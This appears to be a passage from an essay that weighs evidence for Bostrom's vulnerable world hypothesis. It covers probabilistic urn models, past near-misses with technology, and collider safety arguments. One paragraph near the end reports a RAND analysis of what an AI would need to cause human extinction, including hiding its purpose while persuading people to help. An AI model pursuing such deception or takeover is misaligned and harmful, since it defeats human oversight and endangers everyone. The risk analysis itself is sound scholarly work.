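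Suppose instead that someone initially assigns a 50% chance to there being no black balls in the urn. If there are some, she still treats every fraction as equally likely. Ten safe draws are certain if the urn has no black balls, and have a 1 in 11 chance if it has some. After seeing ten safe draws, she therefore lowers her probability that the urn has any black balls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12. Multiplying 1 in 12 by the 48% from before gives a chance of about 4% that the next ten draws include a black ball.

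On this prior, the calculation based on economic output gives about a one in four million chance of a black ball in the next century, instead of 90%. The result now also depends on how much output counts as one draw. If a draw is $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the chance is about one in four thousand. Dividing the same history into smaller draws makes it look like stronger evidence for an urn with no black balls, even though it adds no information.

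This much lower estimate is no more trustworthy than the high one. Safe draws lower the estimate so much because the alternative to an urn with no black balls was one in which, on average, half the balls are black, which nobody worried about technology believes. A more realistic worry is that black balls exist but are rare. The table compares the two priors with a third, which gives a 50% chance that there are no black balls and a 50% chance that one ball in a thousand is black. In each case, ten draws have already been safe.

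| Starting belief | Black ball in the next 10 draws | Black ball in the next 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction equally likely | 48% | 99% |
| 50% none, otherwise every fraction equally likely | 4% | 8% |
| 50% none, otherwise one in a thousand | 0.5% | 31% |

The person with the last set of beliefs has little to fear from the next few inventions but a lot from the next thousand. The ten safe draws have lowered the probability she gives to black balls only from 50% to 49.7%, because ten draws would usually be safe even if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being black.

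A run of safe draws is good evidence that black balls are not common, but weak evidence that there are none. Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one, which supports his view that we should not be confident the hypothesis is false. This does not make a black ball likely in any particular century, and someone who fears rare ones can agree with an optimist that the next invention will almost certainly be harmless.

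### Whether inventors draw blindly

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science and that an urn is a very crude model of how people develop technology.

"Luck" can mean either safety that someone did nothing to earn or a narrow escape from danger. Someone who walks across a field without checking for landmines and reaches the other side is lucky in the first sense. She had a narrow escape only if the field contained mines.

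The easy nukes story is good evidence that our safety was unearned, because in 1933 nobody had a plan for a bomb made of glass and metal, and nobody had checked that one was impossible. It is much weaker evidence of a narrow escape, since such a bomb never was possible. Bostrom could reply that risk depends on what people know when they act, and that the physicists were gambling because they did not know whether the bomb was possible. But that doesn't establish how large the risk was, and a physicist might reasonably have put the chance of such a bomb at one in a million.

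Luck is hard to measure even where historians know a great deal. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on a set of near-misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also reports that other scholars, including John Mueller, think the chance of war was always very low.

Ćirković's main objection to the urn metaphor is that people do not draw from the urn at random. Engineers develop, test and improve each technology in steps, usually starting from existing ones. He thinks researchers could therefore map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" that shows players of strategy games which inventions lead to which. He thinks we should identify the dangerous technologies, the urn's black balls, and avoid developing them.

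Ćirković compares Bostrom's doubts about giving up technology to those of a driver whose car has broken down. A car has tens of thousands of parts, so finding the broken one looks hopeless to the driver, but a mechanic does it every day with a rough picture of what the parts do. Ćirković wants researchers to build a similar picture of technology. He presents this more as an addition to Bostrom's proposals than as a refutation, and admits that one could treat it as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom already recommends.

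Bostrom had already revised the urn model in much this way, as Ćirković acknowledges in a note. Bostrom imagines balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour, so that it makes sense to talk of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He ties some balls together with strings, so that drawing one drags out others, and makes the urn long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. He also replaces the single hand with many people reaching in for wealth and fame.

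These changes answer the objection that the metaphor leaves no room for foresight, but they also make the rule of succession much harder to use. The rule assumes that the balls are well mixed, so that past draws are representative of future ones. If the urn is a long tube, everything drawn so far came from the top, and the colours there may be a poor guide to those further down. This is a problem for anyone who uses the rule, whether it gives them an estimate of 1% or 90%.

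A map could be more useful than a count of past draws, but only if it shows the dangerous technologies before somebody builds them. Ćirković considers the objection that drawing the map is too complex, and replies that people have often wrongly called things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought we would never know what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these mistakes also suggest that the people drawing the map could miss a black ball, since even an inventor of the aeroplane could not foresee what aeroplanes would soon do.

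### Why accidents of nature are a poor test

Nielsen also thinks that invention is directed, but he draws a less comforting conclusion. He considers the argument that easy nukes must be impossible, because if they were trivial to make, one would have gone off already and we would not be here. People have made the same argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. If ice-nine could form easily, some water would have turned into it by chance during Earth's history.

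Nielsen thinks this argument is reasonable in some respects but has a serious flaw. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would try only a tiny fraction of them. An adversary who understood water deeply could go straight to any dangerous ones. Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, so if a weapon has never arisen by chance in nature, that is weak evidence that scientists won't find it. He does not suggest that ice-nine or easy nukes are likely to be possible.

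Natural history can still rule out some dangers. Bostrom concedes in a note that his worse version of global warming may not be realistic, because the air once held about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. If the climate were far more sensitive to it, complex life would probably never have evolved. He then suggests a variation that avoids this problem by using chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They are also powerful greenhouse gases, and nature doesn't produce them in significant quantities. If industry had needed far more of them, and most of the warming had come after a long delay, we could not have drawn reassurance from Earth's past.

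### Harmless inventions that add up

In the simple urn, a white ball is harmless forever. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that white and grey balls can become dangerous together, even if the urn contains no black ball. New technologies depend on older ones. If a system needs every one of its parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, then the chance that the whole system fails is

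1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

With a hundred such parts, each having a 1% chance of failure, the chance is about 63%.

Manheim's example is farming. A traditional farm needed little more than a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and the family could often borrow from neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and so may every other farm in the region. People often don't know about such shared dependencies until they fail. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

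If Manheim is right, each safe draw changes the danger of the next, so the draws are not independent trials of a fixed danger. He adds that a long period with few failures may even make things worse, because companies keep building more complicated systems on top of the old ones until they can no longer go back.

Manheim lists the assumptions behind this argument, which fails if new technologies make critical systems more resilient rather than just more efficient, if the economy becomes rich enough to afford many backups, or if engineers learn to find weak points before they cause trouble. Computer networks already survive many failures because people designed them to. Some white balls also protect us from grey ones, as a vaccine protects people from a disease. We can't tell from the number of past inventions whether the protection or the fragility is growing faster, so Manheim's argument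 makes the past record less reassuring but doesn't make it evidence of danger.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

Another test of the pessimistic reading is whether small groups can do more and more damage over time, as they should if technology were moving toward something like easy nukes. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see data showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes.

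The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. He plotted an index of weapon lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

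This is better evidence than survival alone, because it concerns the mechanism that the pessimists fear. Anyone who expected small groups to become steadily more destructive should worry less because of it. But one of Hanson's readers pointed out that cost matters less than it seems, since a thief does not pay to build the weapon he steals. The evidence also does not weaken Bostrom's worry about states with incentives to attack, and Sandberg's index shows that the weapons available to states have become far more powerful.

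A black ball might also appear without any trend leading up to it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered in a thin protective layer. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But with a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, somebody might set the magnesium alight. Burning magnesium can break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants could have a perfect safety record for thousands of years even though a single discovery could lead to their destruction.

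Hanson also objects on policy grounds. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worries that planning around very unlikely disasters will go badly for the same reason. Some extreme scenarios are reasons for more government and others are reasons for less, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. A person could accept this objection and still think a black ball is possible.

Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument. He now doubts it, partly because of what the last century of science has made possible.

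Neither hypothesis is easy to test. Inventing a cheap technology that killed everyone would refute the friendly one, but nobody would survive to learn from it. Nielsen thinks knowledge of particular dangers can still make either hypothesis more or less plausible. Before people understood nuclear physics, for instance, they had little reason to suspect that two pieces of metal small enough to carry could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said he spoke as an expert in explosives when he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

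## How many technologies could have ended humanity

Surviving harmless inventions such as the bicycle reveals nothing about how often dangerous ones kill everyone, so the technology record is only as strong as the number of real tests in it. To count as one, an invention has to meet three conditions:

1. There is a physical route by which it could kill everyone, and not just a great many people.
2. Somebody built it in a form that could do this, or could readily have done so.
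3. There was some chance that somebody would use it that way, on purpose or by accident.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively able to kill everyone, then tried to find one involving nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, so much of what they found applies whoever makes the attempt.

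### Nuclear weapons

States have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and dropped two on cities, so the only doubt is whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. Vermeer's team concluded that the explosions could not, because people are too numerous and too spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to hit them all.

Famine is the greater danger. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and after one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Wasting less food would help only a little. The world has about eight billion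 people, so even the larger estimate leaves up to three billion alive.

These numbers are very uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, traces the effects from the detonations to the fires, smoke, climate, harvests and finally society. Its committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. For example, researchers don't know how much of a modern city would burn or how high the smoke would rise. Many earlier studies assumed a war with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and the committee's largest scenario has 2,000. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided on the question. Much of the dispute is about whether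 the standard models produce too much soot, and if they do, extinction is even less likely.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances of various disasters in his 2020 book *The Precipice* and explained his estimates in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He puts the risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The 2% includes the permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone is presumably lower.

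Ord had expected to arrive at a higher number. He was most persuaded by current nuclear winter researchers, who don't suggest it could cause extinction and, when asked, say they don't see how it could. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who helped publicize the theory, thought it could. Ord also finds it hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, which has plenty of fish and few targets.

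The researchers' doubts are good evidence, because people who choose to study a danger are usually among those most worried about it. But their doubts concern wars fought with arsenals like today's. Ord asks what would stop states in a future arms race from building ten or a hundred times as many weapons.

### Engineered pathogens

Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Natural pandemics such as the Black Death and the Spanish flu killed between 5% and 14% and about 5% of the world's population, respectively. Natural selection favours diseases that kill only when killing helps them spread, but a person designing a weapon can aim directly at killing.

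Ord thinks scientists who make existing diseases more dangerous in order to study them add only a little to his estimate of the risk, because their creations stay quite similar to the wild versions. Armies have tried to make diseases much worse, but they presumably want their own side to survive. A cult that wants everyone dead so far lacks the means to do it. Ord guesses that groups like this account for more of the risk over the century than states do, because new techniques in biology spread so fast. He thinks it took about a year for students to be able to repeat what leading scientists had done with CRISPR gene editing and gene drives.

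Vermeer's team also considered pandemics a plausible route to extinction. They concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the attacker would have to infect them or kill them some other way.

Outsiders can't easily check how strong the case is. Ord says he held back quite a lot when writing about this, since fully explaining how a pathogen could kill everyone would help somebody do it. He adds that people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things. A sceptic who can't see the best argument doesn't have to accept 1 in 30, but she can't be confident that the risk is close to zero either.

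Ord's estimate is for the next hundred years, not the past period that a survival record covers. Twentieth-century weapons programmes worked largely with existing diseases, such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, none of which could plausibly have killed everyone. For most of the time that people have had biological weapons, nobody could readily have built the kind that Ord fears.

### Gases and doomsday devices

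The chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer clearly meet the condition about use, because factories released them for decades. It is less clear that losing the ozone layer would kill everyone. Ord doubts that ozone loss from a nearby exploding star would do so. He suggests that people could stay indoors and wear protective suits to farm, but the suits would not protect the crops. Governments restricted the chemicals before anyone found out whether humanity could survive without the ozone layer, and industry used bromine compounds, which destroy ozone much more efficiently, only in far smaller quantities.

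Carbon dioxide is a weaker candidate. Vermeer's team judged that ordinary global warming could not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives climate change the same 1 in 1,000 risk as nuclear war. He told 80,000 Hours that extreme warming should get substantially more research, including a search for mechanisms that would begin only at very high temperatures.

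Factories can mass-produce other greenhouse gases that are far more powerful and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth too hot to live on. If he is right, this is the clearest physical route to extinction of any technology considered here. But nobody has had a reason to make so much of these gases, and he stresses that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Our survival was therefore nearly certain, so it provides almost no evidence about AI catastrophe risk.

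The cobalt bomb, the best known of the proposed doomsday devices, is a nuclear weapon wrapped in cobalt. The explosion would turn the cobalt into a radioactive form that loses half its radioactivity in about five years, so people could not wait out the fallout by sheltering for a few weeks. Nobody has built one, but the nuclear powers could have, so it belongs in the count if it would have worked.

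The available evidence is about ordinary fallout. Ord says that fallout from every weapon in the Cold War arsenals at their height would not have threatened extinction, and Vermeer says there are too few warheads today to irradiate all the usable farmland. These findings don't settle whether a state could have caused extinction with weapons built to poison the whole planet. Setting off such weapons would also have poisoned that state, so their only sensible use would have been to threaten others.

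### What the count does

A strict count of technologies that probably could have killed everyone, and that somebody might well have used that way, comes to zero or perhaps one. A generous count, which includes anything experts can't rule out, might reach five or six. Both are far below the thousands of inventions that people have survived.

Suppose every extinction-capable technology carries the same hazard, either 10% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.9ⁿ if the hazard is 10% and 0.999ⁿ if it is 0.1%, so survival favours the lower hazard by a factor of (0.999/0.9)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how survival changes the probabilities for someone who initially thought the two hazards equally likely.

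| Technologies survived | Factor in favour of the lower hazard | Probability that the hazard is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 100 | 34,000 | 0.003% |

Surviving three such technologies barely changes the estimate of AI catastrophe risk, so whether the right count is one or five matters much less than it may seem. A hundred survivals would settle the question for nearly everybody.

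Doubtful entries should count for less than certain ones. If there is only a 50% chance that a technology could have killed everyone, a 10% hazard means a 5% chance that it would have. Surviving three such technologies favours the lower hazard by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.4 for three certain entries, if the doubts about them are independent.

After three survivals, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next extinction-capable technology kills everyone at 20%. Nobody should take this figure literally, because the rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary survival and one imaginary catastrophe to the record, then calculating the share of catastrophes. All three real cases were survivals, so the entire 20% comes from the imaginary catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral starting assumption, adds half a case of each kind and gives 12.5%. Neither calculation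 uses any knowledge about pathogens or bombs.

### Technologies or years

Counting each technology once treats its danger as over, but people still have nuclear weapons and may not survive them indefinitely. Counting this way also gives a technology that has existed for eighty years the same weight as one that appeared last week.

The alternative is to count the years people have lived with each technology. This works well for natural risks, where the record covers about 200,000 years, but nuclear weapons have existed for only 81. Even if they had a 50% chance per century of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 81 years would be 57%.

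The years survived are stronger evidence about the risk of war than about the risk of extinction. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 44%. On Ord's estimate of 5% per century, it would be about 96%. The absence of such a war therefore favours his estimate over the higher one by a factor of about 2.2.

Eighty-one years of peace are 81 tests of whether leaders and early-warning systems will start a war, but they don't show whether a war would kill everyone, including people in New Zealand. If Ord is right that only 2% of such wars would end humanity's potential, humanity had about a 99% chance of avoiding that fate over that period, even with a 1% annual chance of war. Humanity's survival alone is therefore almost no evidence about which estimate of the chance of war is right.

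The danger also varies from year to year. Bostrom puts the Cold War peak at 70,000 warheads, nearly six times today's total. If arsenals were large enough to threaten extinction only for about thirty years around that peak, only those years should be counted, and a 1% annual chance of war would have left a 74% chance of avoiding war throughout. In biology, if Ord is right about how quickly the techniques are spreading, the most dangerous years are still to come, and the earlier, safer ones are a poor guide to them.

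### A dilemma for both sides

Landau-Taylor, the Palladium essayist, argues that neither fallout nor nuclear winter would end civilization. If he is right, people have less to fear from nuclear weapons, but he can't also treat surviving them as evidence that people survive technologies capable of causing extinction. Without nuclear weapons, a strict count of such technologies is probably zero, in which case past survival is no evidence about how people fare with them. An optimist who counts nuclear weapons has to concede that people have already built something that could kill everyone, and that they survived because they didn't use it.

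Conversely, a pessimist who holds that nuclear weapons could have exterminated us must accept that decades of living with them are some evidence that people can handle such technologies. She can give this evidence less weight by arguing that the danger was lower than it might have been for reasons that won't apply next time, or that we escaped narrowly.

Most people should be unsure whether nuclear weapons could ever have caused human extinction. They should give our survival of the nuclear age some weight as evidence, but less than they would if they were sure the weapons could. If a nuclear war had a 2% chance of killing everyone, our survival counts for roughly a fiftieth of what it would if such a war were certain to do so.

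The dilemma mostly disappears for catastrophes short of extinction. Two billion deaths would be about 25% of the world's population, and five billion more than 60%, so if Xia and colleagues are roughly right, nuclear weapons easily exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilization. The nuclear age is therefore a test of whether people can live with a technology that could kill a large share of them. That makes it relevant to the broader question of AI catastrophe, even if it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

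### Whether rarity is reassuring

Optimists can reply that the short list is good news. If only a handful of ten thousand inventions could have killed everyone, such technologies are rare, and the next invention probably isn't one. This argument is sound for an invention chosen at random. By the rule of three, which surgeons use to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen, ten thousand inventions without an extinction suggest a rate of at most about 3 in 10,000. Harmless inventions such as the bicycle count here because the rate covers all inventions.

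But people worry about AI for specific reasons, not as they might about an invention chosen at random. Someone who has eaten ten thousand meals without falling ill, including five with wild mushrooms she picked herself, has good evidence that her next meal will be safe. If she knows that the next meal contains wild mushrooms, the five mushroom meals are the more relevant evidence.

People lived for thousands of years without inventing anything that could plausibly have killed everyone, and then produced nearly every technology on the list within about a century. The list may also be incomplete. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, because immune systems might fail to stop them. The molecules in these bacteria would be mirror images of those in all known life. Few people had listed them as a danger a decade earlier, though nobody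 has made them, so they are not part of the survival record.

Optimists can make a better reply by considering only technologies that serious people thought could end humanity. Several of these seem less deadly after closer study. Fallout from existing arsenals could not reach everybody, people could probably survive a nuclear winter on some coasts, and they could survive ordinary warming at the poles. So when people warn that another technology could kill everyone, there is a fair chance that it can't.

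In most of these cases, some people would survive because they live far from the harm and nothing directs it at them. Soot, for example, is not aimed at survivors in New Zealand. Vermeer's team thought that an AI would have to pursue such survivors to cause extinction. It would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep working after society collapsed. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's report found that AI was unlikely at that time to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer still considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. Distance would protect people much less from such an AI than from soot and fallout.

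## Escapes that depended on facts nobody controlled

Some technologies have turned out safer than they might have been because of facts about nature that nobody chose. For example, it is very hard to set the air on fire with a nuclear bomb, and chlorine destroys ozone less efficiently than bromine does. People who think humanity has been lucky often cite such facts, because the people whose work depended on them did not always know them beforehand.

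### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make light atoms in the air and sea fuse. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains that fusion would release more energy, which might cause more fusion, until the reaction consumed the whole atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately, but Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the American bomb project, was more worried. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

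Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who had attended a meeting about fusion with him and Bethe that July, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller and Konopinski studied it during the war, and in August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test, they wrote a report on it with Cloyd Marvin. The report may not match the wartime reasoning exactly, but it probably shows the kind of argument that reassured the physicists.

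They compared the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose, because the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than escapes from it. The most dangerous gains would come from reactions between pairs of nitrogen nuclei. Much of that energy would pass to electrons, which quickly lose it as radiation. Air is so transparent that this radiation would escape instead of keeping the air hot.

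Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists made worst-case assumptions. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei reacted every time they touched. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to around two at about a hundred billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the electrons would lose additional energy by scattering light, an effect Compton had discovered. The physicists admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for further work.

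Some accounts say the physicists put the chance of ignition at three in a million. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, repeats the figure in his book *The Doomsday Machine* and adds that experimenters knew the chance of a mistake in the calculations could be much higher. The 1946 report gives no probability. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on Physics Forums, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". A safety factor of two is a ratio of energies. Turning it into a probability requires guessing how likely the physicists were to have missed something, so the figure of three in a million could only be a guess of that kind.

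### Castle Bravo

The ignition report allowed for an unknown reaction by assuming it happened as often as it possibly could. Other American bomb designers later wrongly assumed that a different reaction would hardly happen.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* gives the designers' best guess of its yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It produced 15 megatons, more than any other American test.

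The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers expected the lighter kind, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They expected lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the fusion reactions also split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, which gave the bomb much more fuel than the designers expected.

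Bravo was the first of a series of tests. The table gives the yields the designers predicted in January 1954, before the series began. It leaves out one test because the designers chose its bomb only after seeing some of the earlier results.

| Test | Predicted yield in megatons (range) | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4 to 8) | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5 to 7) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33 to 2.5) | 0.11 |
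| Union | 3 to 4 (1 to 6) | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1 to 2.5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five yields fell outside the predicted range, three above it and one below. The predictions for Bravo and Romeo were wrong for the same reason, so these errors are not independent. Still, the designers were among the world's best physicists and had strong reasons to get the predictions right.

The fallout exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation, as well as American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, dispute the common view that the unexpected yield was to blame. They found that two weeks before the test the designers had given 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning. They also argue that a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the inhabited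 atolls, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not much smaller.

Kunkle and Ristvet partly blame an earlier success. Before the first large hydrogen bomb test, code-named Mike, in 1952, planners moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship and asked scientists whether the explosion could cause a tsunami or cool the Earth. Mike did neither, and monitors found surprisingly little fallout. Partly for that reason, the planners of the 1954 tests decided to avoid evacuating the nearby atolls. They treated one good outcome as evidence that the precautions were unnecessary, but most of Mike's debris had gone where their instruments did not find it.

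Bravo shows that experts can leave something important out of a calculation even when lives depend on it. It does not belong on a list of technologies that could have killed everyone, because a yield 2.5 times the prediction could not have ended the world.

### Chlorine and bromine

Nobody had calculated the risk from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before they went on sale. Companies began making them around 1930, mainly as refrigerants, and valued them because they react with almost nothing. In 1973 James Lovelock, an independent scientist who had built a very sensitive detector, showed that roughly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air, according to Physics Today (1995). In 1974, after CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that the chemicals would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and that the chlorine would destroy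 ozone.

Even after the discovery, scientists underestimated the damage. In 1985 British researchers reported a drastic loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the Nobel Prize's *Press release* describes as at times far greater than earlier calculations had suggested.

Chlorine is so destructive because it acts as a catalyst, which means that the reaction does not use it up:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

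A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), gives it to a loose oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen (O₂), and is then free to attack more ozone. One atom can do this thousands of times. The damage is usually limited because chlorine soon gets stuck in other compounds, such as hydrogen chloride, that do not attack ozone. Over Antarctica, reactions on the surface of very cold clouds set it free again, according to the Nobel Prize summary of the 1995 chemistry prize, and this is why the ozone hole appears there.

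Bromine goes through similar reactions, but it forms inactive compounds less often, and sunlight easily breaks those compounds up. A much larger share of it therefore stays active, even without cold clouds, and each atom destroys dozens of times as much ozone as a chlorine atom does.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 prize with Rowland and Molina, argued in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. The summary of his lecture at the physics laboratory CERN, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, reports that he concluded that "mankind has indeed been very lucky".

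### Collider safety and flawed arguments

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and critics have suggested three ways this could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a small black hole that swallows the planet. It might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and probably leave nothing alive.

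Physicists reply that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than a collider can produce, and the Moon and stars are still there. Nielsen's point about ice-nine, that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules have occurred in nature, has less force here, because a collision between two particles is simple enough to have occurred naturally a vast number of times.

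The argument is incomplete because any strange matter created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving fast and might pass straight through, whereas two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave it moving slowly. Physicists therefore considered whether strange matter from cosmic rays colliding with each other in space would have destroyed stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, they calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year.

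Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, then the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

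A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide mistakes into three kinds: slips in calculation, models that leave out something the underlying theory covers (their example is Castle Bravo), and theories that are wrong. Lord Kelvin, for instance, estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

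The Brookhaven argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the physicists reported. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument, which had used Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for observation selection.

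But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake, they calculated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the most important number in the formula is often the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we know very little about this number. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a one in ten thousand chance of a flaw and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, which they think nobody should assume without an argument. Their demand is reasonable, but it may not be hard to meet. If a proof of safety fails, we are back where we were without it, and even then few physicists would have expected a collider to destroy the Earth.

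Several independent arguments are safer than one. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. They then argued that any that did not evaporate would keep an electric charge, in which case the danger would already have shown up in nature. Finally, they argued that if the black holes were both stable and neutral, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger, which is much more convincing than a single tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no one's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a figure that small.

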